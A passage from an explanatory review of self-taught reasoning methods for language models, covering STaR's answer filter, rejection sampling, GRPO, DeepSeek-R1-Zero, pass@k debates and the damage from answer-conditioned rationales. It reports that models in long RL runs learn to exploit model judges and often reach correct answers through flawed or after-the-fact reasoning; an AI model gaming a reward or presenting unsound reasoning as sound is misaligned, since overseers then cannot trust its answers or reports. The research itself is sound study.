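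The comparison with people is better evidence about the human explanations than about STaR. Zelikman and colleagues point out that Rajani and colleagues' collection of these explanations has serious quality problems. One version contains the sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" more than 400 times and "This word was most relevant" more than 150 times. The ranking task included the sentence about rivers as the human explanation for why fungus grows in a cave.

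GSM8K was much harder for GPT-J. Few-shot prompting solved 3.1% of the test problems, and if the rate was similar on the training problems, the first round produced only about 230 rationales. By the end, the model trained on a quarter of the problems and solved 10.1% of the test set. Training on answers alone gave 5.8%, while Cobbe and colleagues got 20.6% by training a different 6-billion-parameter model on human solutions.

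Hints made almost no difference here. They added rationales for only 1.2% of the training problems, and test accuracy rose from 10.1% to 10.7%, a gain of about eight problems. The version with hints also ran for 12 more rounds, which could explain the gain.

GPT-J's solutions had the same number of calculation steps as the human ones in 53% to 57% of cases. When the numbers differed, GPT-J usually took fewer steps. Occasionally it had found a valid shortcut. One problem describes a van with 180 bottles of cider, beer and mixtures of the two, and asks how many the first house receives if it gets half of each kind. The human solution works through each kind separately in seven steps, while GPT-J halved 180. More often, a much shorter solution meant the model had made a mistake and reached the right number by accident.

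### What the answer filter lets through

Zelikman and colleagues assume that rationales which lead to correct answers are better than those which don't. This is true on average, but on a multiple-choice question a bad rationale still has a fair chance of leading to the correct answer.

Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions. On 300 of them it reasons soundly and always gets the right answer. On the other 700 it writes something that sounds plausible and picks a choice at random. With five choices, a fifth of the guesses are right, so 140 bad rationales pass along with the 300 good ones, and they make up 32% of the training set. With two choices, half the guesses pass, and the bad rationales outnumber the good ones. In general, if a share $s$ of the rationales is sound and each question has $k$ choices, the bad share of what passes is

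$$\frac{(1-s)/k}{s+(1-s)/k}.$$

| Procedure | Sound rationales kept | Lucky guesses kept | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 300 | 700 | 70% |
| Two choices, one attempt | 300 | 350 | 54% |
| Five choices, one attempt | 300 | 140 | 32% |
| Five choices, up to ten attempts | 300 | 625 | 68% |

In the bottom row, the model may try each question up to ten times, and the filter keeps the first attempt that reaches the correct answer. The chance that ten random guesses all miss is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, so the filter removes only 75 of the 700 guessed questions, and the other 625 enter the training set.

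Instead of giving hints, one can sample more often and more randomly until the model happens to get the answer. Zelikman and colleagues tried this at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, and the resulting models were worse than those from the plain loop. More random sampling produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and training on that reasoning hurt performance on new questions. On sums, the scratchpads eventually became meaningless and the model stopped improving. This is a little surprising, because a faulty scratchpad rarely ends in the right sum. Perhaps the model had learned to add short numbers without using its working. Repeated sampling is also slow, since ten attempts take about ten times as long as one. But the damage was small on CommonsenseQA, where generating the training examples at a temperature of 0.5 gave 72.0% accuracy, half a point below the main result.

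The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much bad reasoning went into STaR's training. GPT-J's few-shot accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 36.6%. If everything beyond random guessing was sound reasoning, about 43% of the rationales in the first round reached the right answer by luck. But simple tricks, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question, score about 30% on this dataset without any reasoning. If GPT-J's guesses were that good, the share reached by luck was about three quarters. At the final accuracy of 72.5%, the two estimates fall to 9% and 16%. These estimates are generous to the model because they count every correct answer above the guessing rate as well reasoned.

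Some of the bad rationales are easy to recognize. In one question, a squirrel has run up to its home, and GPT-J has to answer what a small dog is likely to be barking up. It wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer is a tree. Another common pattern is to restate the question as a requirement and assert that the chosen answer meets it, with no further reasoning.

Numerical answers are harder to guess, but bad reasoning can still produce correct ones. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) includes a problem about Jo, who is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. The model calculated that she had 120 pages left and had read "-30 pages" in the past hour, then ignored the minus sign and got the correct answer of 4 hours. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such cases from a small 2025 model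 into six types. In one type, the "miracle step" of the title, the correct result appears with no intelligible connection to the steps before it.

Stronger models still often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter model to check three other models' correct solutions to a set of mathematics problems, and it found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of those solutions. When the researchers trained a model by rewarding correct answers, its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct solutions stayed at around 30%. The exact figures depend on the judging model, and the researchers noticed that many models judge too strictly, objecting to things like an unsimplified fraction.

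### How much the filter matters

The filter seems to have been essential for GPT-J, even though it lets through so much bad reasoning. Training on all of the model's rationales, right or wrong, gave only 42.1% on CommonsenseQA. Zelikman and colleagues also tried a filter that needs no correct answers. This filter kept a rationale if the answer agreed with the majority of several attempts, and training on the result gave 45.5%. Both scores beat few-shot prompting but are well below the 60.0% from training on correct answers with no rationales.

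That last comparison suggests that the filter both removes some bad reasoning and ensures that every training text ends in a correct answer, which the model can learn from even if the rationale is worthless. These experiments can't separate the two effects.

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports a very different result for newer models. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems, of which 22,222 had correct answers and 25,778 had incorrect ones. The researchers then fine-tuned some models on only the correct solutions and others on only the incorrect ones. On mathematics, training on the incorrect solutions gave most of the improvement that training on the correct ones did. On tests of general reasoning, science and coding, the average difference between the two was very small.

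The two results are easier to reconcile if one considers how much of a wrong rationale may be correct. *Shape of Thought* (2025) treats a written solution as a mixture of correct and incorrect steps. A long mathematics solution with one error can still contain many correct steps, which an answer filter discards. When a two-sentence rationale for a commonsense question reaches a wrong answer, it usually contains little else to learn from, and a model trained on it also learns the wrong answer. The newer models had probably already been trained on a great deal of mathematical reasoning, so they may have depended less on correct answers.

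Lucky rationales may also do more harm later in training. When Ding and colleagues penalized solutions with flawed reasoning as if their answers had been wrong, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up more accurate on AIME problems. They concluded that correct answers with flawed reasoning help a model while it can't yet produce sound solutions, but hold it back later. This fits STaR's first rounds on CommonsenseQA, where a training set with many lucky guesses was still good enough to start the loop.

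### What the loop needs to get started

The model must perform above chance at the start, or the filter has nothing to select. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, a smaller model, could not start the loop even on addition problems.

The obstacle for small models may be a lack of initial competence rather than size. For *STaR-plus*, a student project at Stanford, Sinha ran the loop on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The model had to infer a rule from examples, such as replacing every vowel with "mx", and apply it to a new word. Sinha first fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples with rationales written by people, then ran five rounds of STaR on another 1,000. Accuracy rose from 38% to 43%, about the same as training on human rationales for all 3,000 examples. So a very small model can improve through the loop, but this one started with 2,000 human rationales instead of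 ten.

A high chance of guessing correctly causes the opposite problem, because many rationales pass the filter but it can't reliably exclude the bad ones. Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes-or-no decisions produce many poor rationales, which is consistent with the two-choice row in the table above. *Gazal-R1* (2025), on a medical model, reports the same problem with multiple-choice exam questions, where a completely illogical argument can still end in the right letter. It suggests scoring the individual steps of a rationale as well as its answer. Zelikman and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2022, using Cobbe and colleagues' verifiers, which are models trained to judge whether a solution is correct, but they left filtering out bad reasoning with correct answers as an open problem.

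## Later versions of the loop, up to reinforcement learning

STaR's answer filter discards a model's failed attempts, so the model trains mostly on questions it can already answer. Several later methods correct this imbalance or use the failed attempts. By 2025, the best-known successor was a form of reinforcement learning.

### The rationale as a hidden variable

A dataset of questions and answers leaves out how anyone got from one to the other. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treat the missing rationale as a hidden variable, meaning something that affects the data but that nobody recorded. The probability that a model gives the correct answer $y$ to a question $x$ is then a sum over every rationale $r$ it might write:

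$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{r} p(r\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,r)$$

A rationale normally ends by stating its answer, so the last factor is 1 if $r$ reaches $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. This factor, written $c(r)$, is the answer filter. The whole sum is the model's success rate on the question.

Training can aim to raise the success rate itself or its logarithm. In both cases it follows the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises the chosen quantity fastest. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ for any probability, the gradient of the success rate is

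$$\nabla p(y\mid x)=\sum_{r} p(r\mid x)\;c(r)\;\nabla\log p(r\mid x).$$

The last factor is the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning on $r$ would move the weights. So to follow this gradient, one samples rationales, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes on them, which is roughly what STaR does. The gradient of the logarithm is the same expression divided by the success rate:

$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\frac{\nabla p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

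Suppose a model attempts each of two problems ten times, with a 90% success rate on the first and 10% on the second. On average, it produces nine correct rationales for the first problem and one for the second. If every correct rationale counts equally, nine tenths of the training goes to a problem the model can already solve. Dividing each rationale's weight by the model's success rate on that problem makes the two problems count equally, since each rationale for the first then has a ninth of the weight of the one for the second. STaR favors the first problem even more than unweighted sampling with ten attempts does, because it makes only one attempt at each problem, choosing the most probable token at each step. It therefore usually fails the second problem and drops it unless a hint helps.

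With the logarithm, raising a success rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. This can backfire when answers are easy to guess. On a multiple-choice question that the model can't do, most of its correct answers are lucky guesses, and dividing by the success rate gives the rationales behind them more weight.

### Changing one part of the loop

The simplest change is to sample more solutions. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on the human solutions in GSM8K, then had each model write 100 solutions to every training problem. They removed solutions with wrong answers or faulty arithmetic and kept one for each distinct list of equations. They then trained the original model on both the human and generated solutions. This method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning,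 raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model from 35.9% to 41.7%.

The 33-billion-parameter model did not improve. It wrote more correct solutions per problem than the smallest model (88.7 against 53.3) but fewer distinct ones (2.78 against 5.25), so variety seems to matter more than quantity. When the researchers pooled solutions from several models, the smallest reached 49.3%, though it was then also learning from larger models.

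In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) sampled many solutions per problem over several rounds, using Google's PaLM 2 models. Their method, ReST-EM, is named after expectation-maximization, a standard procedure for hidden variables that alternates between filling in the hidden values with the current model and refitting the model to the completed data. As in STaR, each round of fine-tuning starts from the original model. On MATH and a set of programming problems, training on the model's own filtered solutions worked better than training on human ones, although most of the benefit came in the first couple of rounds. Singh and colleagues left out STaR's hints because, in early trials, hints produced many more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning.

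Phan and colleagues' method, TRICE, aims to maximize the logarithm of the success rate. It stores one rationale for each question, and the model writes the first one with a hint if necessary. At every training step, the model makes a new attempt at a batch of questions, and each attempt replaces the stored rationale only if it is correct. The model then trains on the correct stored rationales, so a hard question still contributes to training even if the model last solved it long ago. A refinement also lowers the probability of incorrect attempts, which makes the gradient estimates less noisy.

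The researchers tested TRICE on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 varied reasoning tasks with about 150 training examples each. They kept the weights of a PaLM 2 model fixed and trained a short sequence of vectors placed before the question, which takes fewer computing resources than fine-tuning.

| Training method | GSM8K (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 19.4 | 70.4 |
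| Human rationales | 58.6 | – |
| STaR | 53.5 | 62.0 |
| Rejection sampling | 77.9 | 64.6 |
| TRICE | 74.7 | 72.8 |

By the end of training, STaR had no correct rationale for about a fifth of the GSM8K training problems, and TRICE had none for about 1%. Neglecting hard problems may have lowered STaR's scores, but memorization may have too. STaR trains for many steps on one fixed set of rationales, and on these small datasets the model nearly memorized them, then wrote the same ones in the next round. Rejection sampling, which here means averaging over the correct rationales among several new attempts, also avoids this memorization, and it did better than TRICE on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, STaR did worse than training on answers alone.

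*V-STaR* (2024) uses both the correct and incorrect solutions from the loop to train a separate verifier, which can then choose among several solutions to a new problem. It trains the verifier with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a correct solution relative to an incorrect one. This produced better verifiers than Cobbe and colleagues' approach. *AdaSTaR* (2025) keeps the filter but adapts which problems the model attempts as training proceeds.

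*Quiet-STaR* (2024) replaces the question-and-answer dataset with ordinary web text. The model writes a short "thought" after every token of the text, between two special markers. Training favours thoughts that make the actual next words more probable, so the rest of the text takes the place of the correct answer. This improved the model's performance on separate reasoning tasks, but writing a thought after every token is slow. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) describes a staged version of the training, after which the model predicts the next token without writing thoughts.

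### Reinforcement learning from checked answers

STaR and ReST-EM collect a large batch of solutions, train on it, and only then sample again. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples some solutions, an automatic check gives each a reward, and training adjusts the weights slightly before the model samples more. The training text therefore comes from the current model or a very recent version of it. Training also uses incorrect solutions, by making them less probable.

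A common algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each question, the model writes a group of solutions. If the group's rewards have average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a solution with reward $R$ gets a score called its advantage:

$$A=\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Training raises the probability of solutions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

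If the model solves a problem in nine of ten attempts, the mean reward is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Each correct solution gets an advantage of +0.33 and the incorrect one gets −3. If the model solves a problem only once in ten attempts, the correct solution gets +3 and each incorrect one gets −0.33. A rare success therefore counts nine times as much as a routine one. If all ten attempts succeed or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

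The full GRPO formula guards against large changes to the model in two ways. It limits the effect of any token whose probability has already moved far since the solution was sampled, and it penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the best-known example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, and applied GRPO without first fine-tuning it on any rationales. In the prompt, they told the model to write its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. They rewarded it for following this format and for answering correctly. A program compared mathematical answers with the reference and ran code on test cases. The researchers didn't use a trained model as the judge because they had found that models learn to exploit such judges in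 long training runs.

| | STaR | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt during training | About ten worked examples | Instructions on format only |
| Attempts per question | One, then another with a hint if it fails | 16, at temperature 1, with no hints |
| Correct solutions | All count equally | Count for more when they are rare |
| Incorrect solutions | Discarded | Made less probable |
| Training between rounds of sampling | A fresh copy of the original model trains on the whole new dataset | The current model continues, with 16 small updates |

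Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 solutions in each, more than five million in total. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the model took the most common of 16 answers. The solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. The model increasingly checked its work, tried other approaches and wrote "wait" before reconsidering a step.

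But its rationales were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so for the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. This model scored only 59.0% on AIME. Further reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished model scored 79.8%.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed no human rationales during reinforcement learning, but its base model had already been trained on many. The pre-training data contained a large amount of mathematics and code, and web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this exposure allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

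### New ability or better odds

On that description, reinforcement learning might only make a model choose its best existing solutions more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will probably fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. With a large $k$, pass@k therefore measures how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

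Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models were better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as the number of attempts $k$ grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. The base model also assigned high probability to solutions written by the trained model, although this test used only two problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes sampling more efficient but narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

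Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that a base model given enough attempts can reach correct answers through bad reasoning. They counted an attempt as successful only if another language model also judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts $k$ up to 1,024.

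Lucky answers can't explain the whole result, though. Yue and colleagues had read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of those problems. They also saw the same reversal on programming problems, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely.

Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that GRPO favours sound reasoning even though it checks only answers. Let $p_c$ be the share of rationales that are sound, $\alpha$ the chance that a sound one reaches the correct answer, and $\beta$ the chance that an unsound one does. For a large group whose rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average advantages are

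$$\text{sound: }\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \text{unsound: }-\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

When $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, sound rationales gain on average and unsound ones lose. But an unsound rationale that reaches the correct answer gets the same positive advantage as a sound one that does. This is consistent with Ding and colleagues' finding that the share of correct solutions with flawed reasoning hardly changed during training.

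Other researchers trace the loss of range to the way reinforcement learning weights problems. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, compare methods by how much they value a small rise in the success rate on a problem. Their formulas give these weights:

| Current success rate | Plain success rate | GRPO | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 100 |
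| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.01 |

GRPO values progress on a problem that the model solves 99% of the time as much as progress on one that it solves 1% of the time. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this contributes to the loss of range when the training set contains many easy problems. Their alternative, MaxRL, divides by the mean reward in each group instead of the standard deviation. As the number of samples grows, this approaches the gradient of the logarithm, which also equals a weighted sum of the gradients of pass@k for every $k$:

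$$\nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

They trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested each on four benchmarks. GRPO lowered pass@k at large $k$, as in the earlier experiments. In seven of the eight comparisons, MaxRL scored higher on this measure than both the base model and the GRPO version, and its single-attempt accuracy was as good as GRPO's or better. This is strong evidence that the narrowing comes from a particular training objective and that reinforcement learning can avoid it.

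The total number of solvable problems can also conceal gains and losses on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks which problems a model can solve within 256 attempts during training. Some problems became solvable, but more stopped being solvable, so the total fell. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight initial attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

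The distinction between new ability and better odds is also less clear for long solutions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of steps shrinks exponentially with the chain's length. If a model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, it completes the chain about once in a million attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 12% of the time. Training that only makes familiar steps more reliable can therefore make a practically unsolvable problem solvable in a few attempts.

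Evidence from inside the models is mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end, which suggests that training built something new. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found no change across 13 stages of training in how well a 1-billion-parameter model represents reasoning mistakes. However, the model's accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there may have been little change to detect. Its pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta take these figures as evidence that the base model already had the knowledge. The high starting pass@256 supports this view, but its rise is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues observed.

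Much of the gain in these experiments comes from more reliably finding solutions the base model could already produce, but training can also extend what the model can solve. All of these comparisons use fairly small models and modest amounts of training, so they provide little evidence about the limits of much larger runs.

### The starting model and the training problems

Two models of the same size can respond differently to the same reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models played poorly at first, but after 250 training steps Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

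The researchers looked for four habits in the models' solutions: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. To test whether the habits explained Qwen's larger improvement, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display them. With reinforcement learning, Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. When they instead fine-tuned Llama on empty rationales or on meaningless filler of the same length, its score stayed at 30% to 35%, so the gain came from the habits and not from the extra length.

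Solutions with wrong answers prepared the model just as well as correct ones, provided they showed the habits. This makes sense if reinforcement learning can correct wrong answers later but can only strengthen habits that already appear in some successful attempts. Countdown solutions might teach habits that are useful only in Countdown, so the researchers also tried further pre-training on ordinary mathematical web pages, selected and adapted to contain more of the four habits. With this training, Llama again caught up with Qwen.

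The choice of training problems can be just as decisive. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues proved this for a simple puzzle in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (January 2026). The model receives a starting point and a shuffled list of arrows that form two separate chains of $n$ points each. It must name the last point on the starting point's chain. It can write down other points first, and it stops when it writes the end of either chain. The reward is 1 for the correct end and 0 for the other, regardless of which points the model wrote before it.

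If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with a fixed number of layers can solve every such puzzle in one step. A transformer can solve them by following the arrows one at a time, but much less efficient methods, such as wandering back and forth along the correct chain, earn the same reward. The proof concerns a simplified transformer with one layer. At the start, this model is slightly more likely to step forward than back, and it sometimes jumps to the other chain.

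The first result is that training succeeds if a fixed share of the training puzzles start within a few steps of the end. The theorem also requires the remaining puzzles to start far from the end, but the researchers think this condition is unnecessary. The model learns to step forward with a probability as close to 1 as desired, in a time that grows roughly with $n^2$. It then follows the arrows from any starting point, including ones farther from the end than any in training.

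The second result is that training fails if every puzzle starts at least a certain fraction of the chain away from the end. The model's behaviour then stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with $n$. From so far away, an untrained model will almost certainly jump between chains before it finishes, after which it is equally likely to reach either end. It is right about half the time, and taking slightly better steps hardly changes this, so the rewards carry almost no information about the reasoning. Giving hard problems more weight wouldn't help here, because successes on them are mostly luck.

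Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had to work out the value of a variable from a set of linked equations. On test problems of complexity 15, training only on that complexity gave 52.9% accuracy, while an even mixture of complexities from 1 to 15 gave 96.2%. Even a mixture that stopped at 10 gave 91.6%, but training only on very simple problems failed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* also reports that, with the same number of sampled solutions, problems of medium difficulty gave the best average results on five mathematics benchmarks in all three model settings.

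## Writing the rationale with the answer in view

A model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, whether it is trained with STaR's answer filter or with reinforcement learning. Rationalization avoids this by showing the model the correct answer before it writes the rationale. Rationales written this way pass the filter almost automatically, but recent experiments show that training on them can badly damage a strong model.

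### Why a known answer should help

It is often easier to explain why an answer is right than to find it. Zelikman and colleagues put this in terms of probability. Without a hint, the model samples rationales from $p(r\mid x)$. With one, it samples from $p(r\mid x,y)$, which may be a better place to look. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, made the argument precise with Bayes' rule:

$$p(r\mid x,y)=\frac{p(y\mid x,r)}{p(y\mid x)}\;p(r\mid x)$$

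The fraction compares the chance of the correct answer after rationale $r$ with the model's average chance. Rationales that do better than average become more probable, and the rest become less so. Suppose a tenth of a model's rationales are sound and reach the correct answer 90% of the time, while the others reach it 10% of the time. The average chance is then 18%, and conditioning on the correct answer raises the share of sound rationales from 10% to 50%.

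A "better" rationale here means only that it makes the correct answer more likely. *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) extends the proof to other measures of quality, but only by assuming that quality and correctness don't conflict.

The answer filter samples exactly from the formula's $p(r\mid x,y)$ by having the model write many rationales without a hint and keeping those that end in the correct answer. A prompt that shows the answer and asks for an argument for it samples from a different distribution, which may include texts the model would almost never write unaided. So the proof supports filtering at least as much as it supports hints.

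Still, hints can yield rationales for problems where filtering leaves none. Lin and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, the answers to 50 hard questions it had failed in all eight attempts. GPT-5, acting as a strict judge, rated more than half of the resulting rationales coherent and free of any sign that the model had seen the answer. Their training method, RAVR, rewards a hinted rationale only if it makes the correct answer more likely than the model's unaided reasoning does, and brings the hinted and unaided distributions closer together. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the model scored 40.9% after training with RAVR and 35.4% after training with an ordinary reinforcement learning method.

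### The same problems with and without the answer

In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the hint. They used Qwen3-8B, which already solves 95.2% of MATH-500. For each math training problem, the model wrote two answer-blind rationales, with only the problem in the prompt, and two answer-conditioned ones, with a prompt that also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that reaches it. They applied the same answer filter to both kinds and kept the 935 problems that had a correct rationale of each. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the answer-blind rationales and another on the answer-conditioned ones, with identical settings and no hint in the training text.

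| Test | Trained on answer-blind rationales (%) | Trained on answer-conditioned rationales (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Minerva | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 |

These are averages over three training runs. The answer-blind copy did as well on MATH-500 as the original model, so nearly all of the 16-point gap comes from the answer-conditioned copy getting worse. The gap was zero on the easiest level of MATH-500 and about 20 points on the two hardest. The two AIME years contain only 60 problems, but the gap there was at least 26 points in every run. The same thing happened with programming problems, where the hint was a reference solution and the filter was a set of tests. On the benchmark MBPP+, the answer-blind copy passed 68.3% and the answer-conditioned copy 58.8%.

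The answer-conditioned rationales were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, so the second copy might have had less reasoning to learn from. To check this, the researchers cut each answer-blind rationale to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart and trained again. The model scored 95.0% on MATH-500, which rules out length as the cause.

The rationales did differ in where they stated the answer. The correct answer appeared within the first fifth of the text in 47.4% of the answer-conditioned rationales, compared with 26.6% of the answer-blind ones. The models trained on them showed the same pattern. On MATH-500, with no answer in the prompt, the answer-conditioned copy gave its own final answer early in 48.7% of its solutions, compared with 36.5% for the answer-blind copy. The answer-conditioned copy also wrote longer solutions, although it had trained on shorter ones, and it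 reached the length limit without producing a usable answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other copy. Lee and colleagues conclude that it had learned to argue for an answer it already had rather than search for one.

To test whether the early answers caused the harm, they split the answer-conditioned rationales into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that didn't, and trained a copy of the model on each set. In one run, the copy trained on the early-answer set scored 64.2% on MATH-500, and the other scored 86.2%. Early answers might be more common on certain kinds of problem, so they also trained copies on the answer-blind rationales for the same two groups of problems. Those copies scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the difference in problems doesn't explain the gap. Over three runs, training on the early-answer set gave scores 16.9 points lower than training on the other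 set, after allowing for the difference between the answer-blind copies.

Then they deleted the line in each early-set rationale that first stated the answer. Removing these lines, about 1.4% of the text, raised accuracy from 64.2% to 88.8%. The late set's result shows that some harm remains even without an early answer.

The wording of the request turned out to matter more than the sight of the answer:

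| Prompt used to write the rationales | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer shown, with a request to argue towards it | 78.9 |
| Answer shown, with an instruction to derive the solution first and give the answer only at the end | 90.7 |
| Answer shown, neutral instruction ("final-check") | 93.7 |
| Answer shown, neutral instruction ("out-of-band") | 94.3 |
| Answer not shown | 95.1 |

With the neutral instructions, seeing the answer lowered the score by about one point. The true drop may be nearer two points, because those copies were trained with a slightly different set-up, and an answer-blind copy trained with that set-up scored 96.2% in one run.

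In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B could solve all 935 problems unaided, whereas STaR gives hints only for problems that the model has failed. Lee and colleagues therefore also built a training set using STaR's procedure, and hinted rationales made up 45.8% of it. The model scored 91.2% on MATH-500 when trained on the whole set and 95.2% when trained without the hinted rationales. The hinted rationales lowered the score by less than their share of the data would suggest, perhaps because they covered new problems.

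### Why STaR gained from hints

In STaR, hints raised accuracy by 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.6 on GSM8K. One possible reason is that picking the right option in a commonsense question takes little derivation, so a rationale written backwards from the answer may do little harm. Lee and colleagues favour this explanation because their two copies scored about the same on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, the answer-blind copy scored 37.6% and the answer-conditioned copy 40.2%. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, they scored 54.8% and 54.0%.

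This support is weaker than it seems, because both copies had trained on mathematics. The result shows that the bad habit didn't hurt them on multiple-choice tests, but not that hinted rationales for multiple-choice questions are safe to train on. The tests may also have drawn on little of the model's reasoning. Qwen3-8B scored only 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond before any of this training, while Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured 58.1% for the same model in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. And STaR's hints greatly sped up learning on sums, where the model writes out a derivation. GSM8K also needs derivation, but hinted rationales made up too little of the training text there to have done much good or harm.

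The strength of the starting model explains more. GPT-J solved about 3% of GSM8K problems and almost no two-digit sums, so it had no good method to lose, and a hinted rationale could show it steps that it couldn't yet produce. Qwen3-8B already had a method that worked, and the new training partly replaced it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, another of the models Lee and colleagues tested, falls in between. Training on answer-conditioned rationales raised its MATH-500 score from 79.6% to 82.4%, but answer-blind rationales for the same problems raised it to 89.7%, so the smaller gain isn't evidence that hints helped.

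Starting accuracy doesn't fully explain the loss from hints. Across eight models, the loss had a correlation of 0.76 with starting accuracy and 0.96 with how much more often a model gave the answer early when it could see the answer. The second correlation held after the researchers controlled for starting accuracy, though eight models is a small sample.

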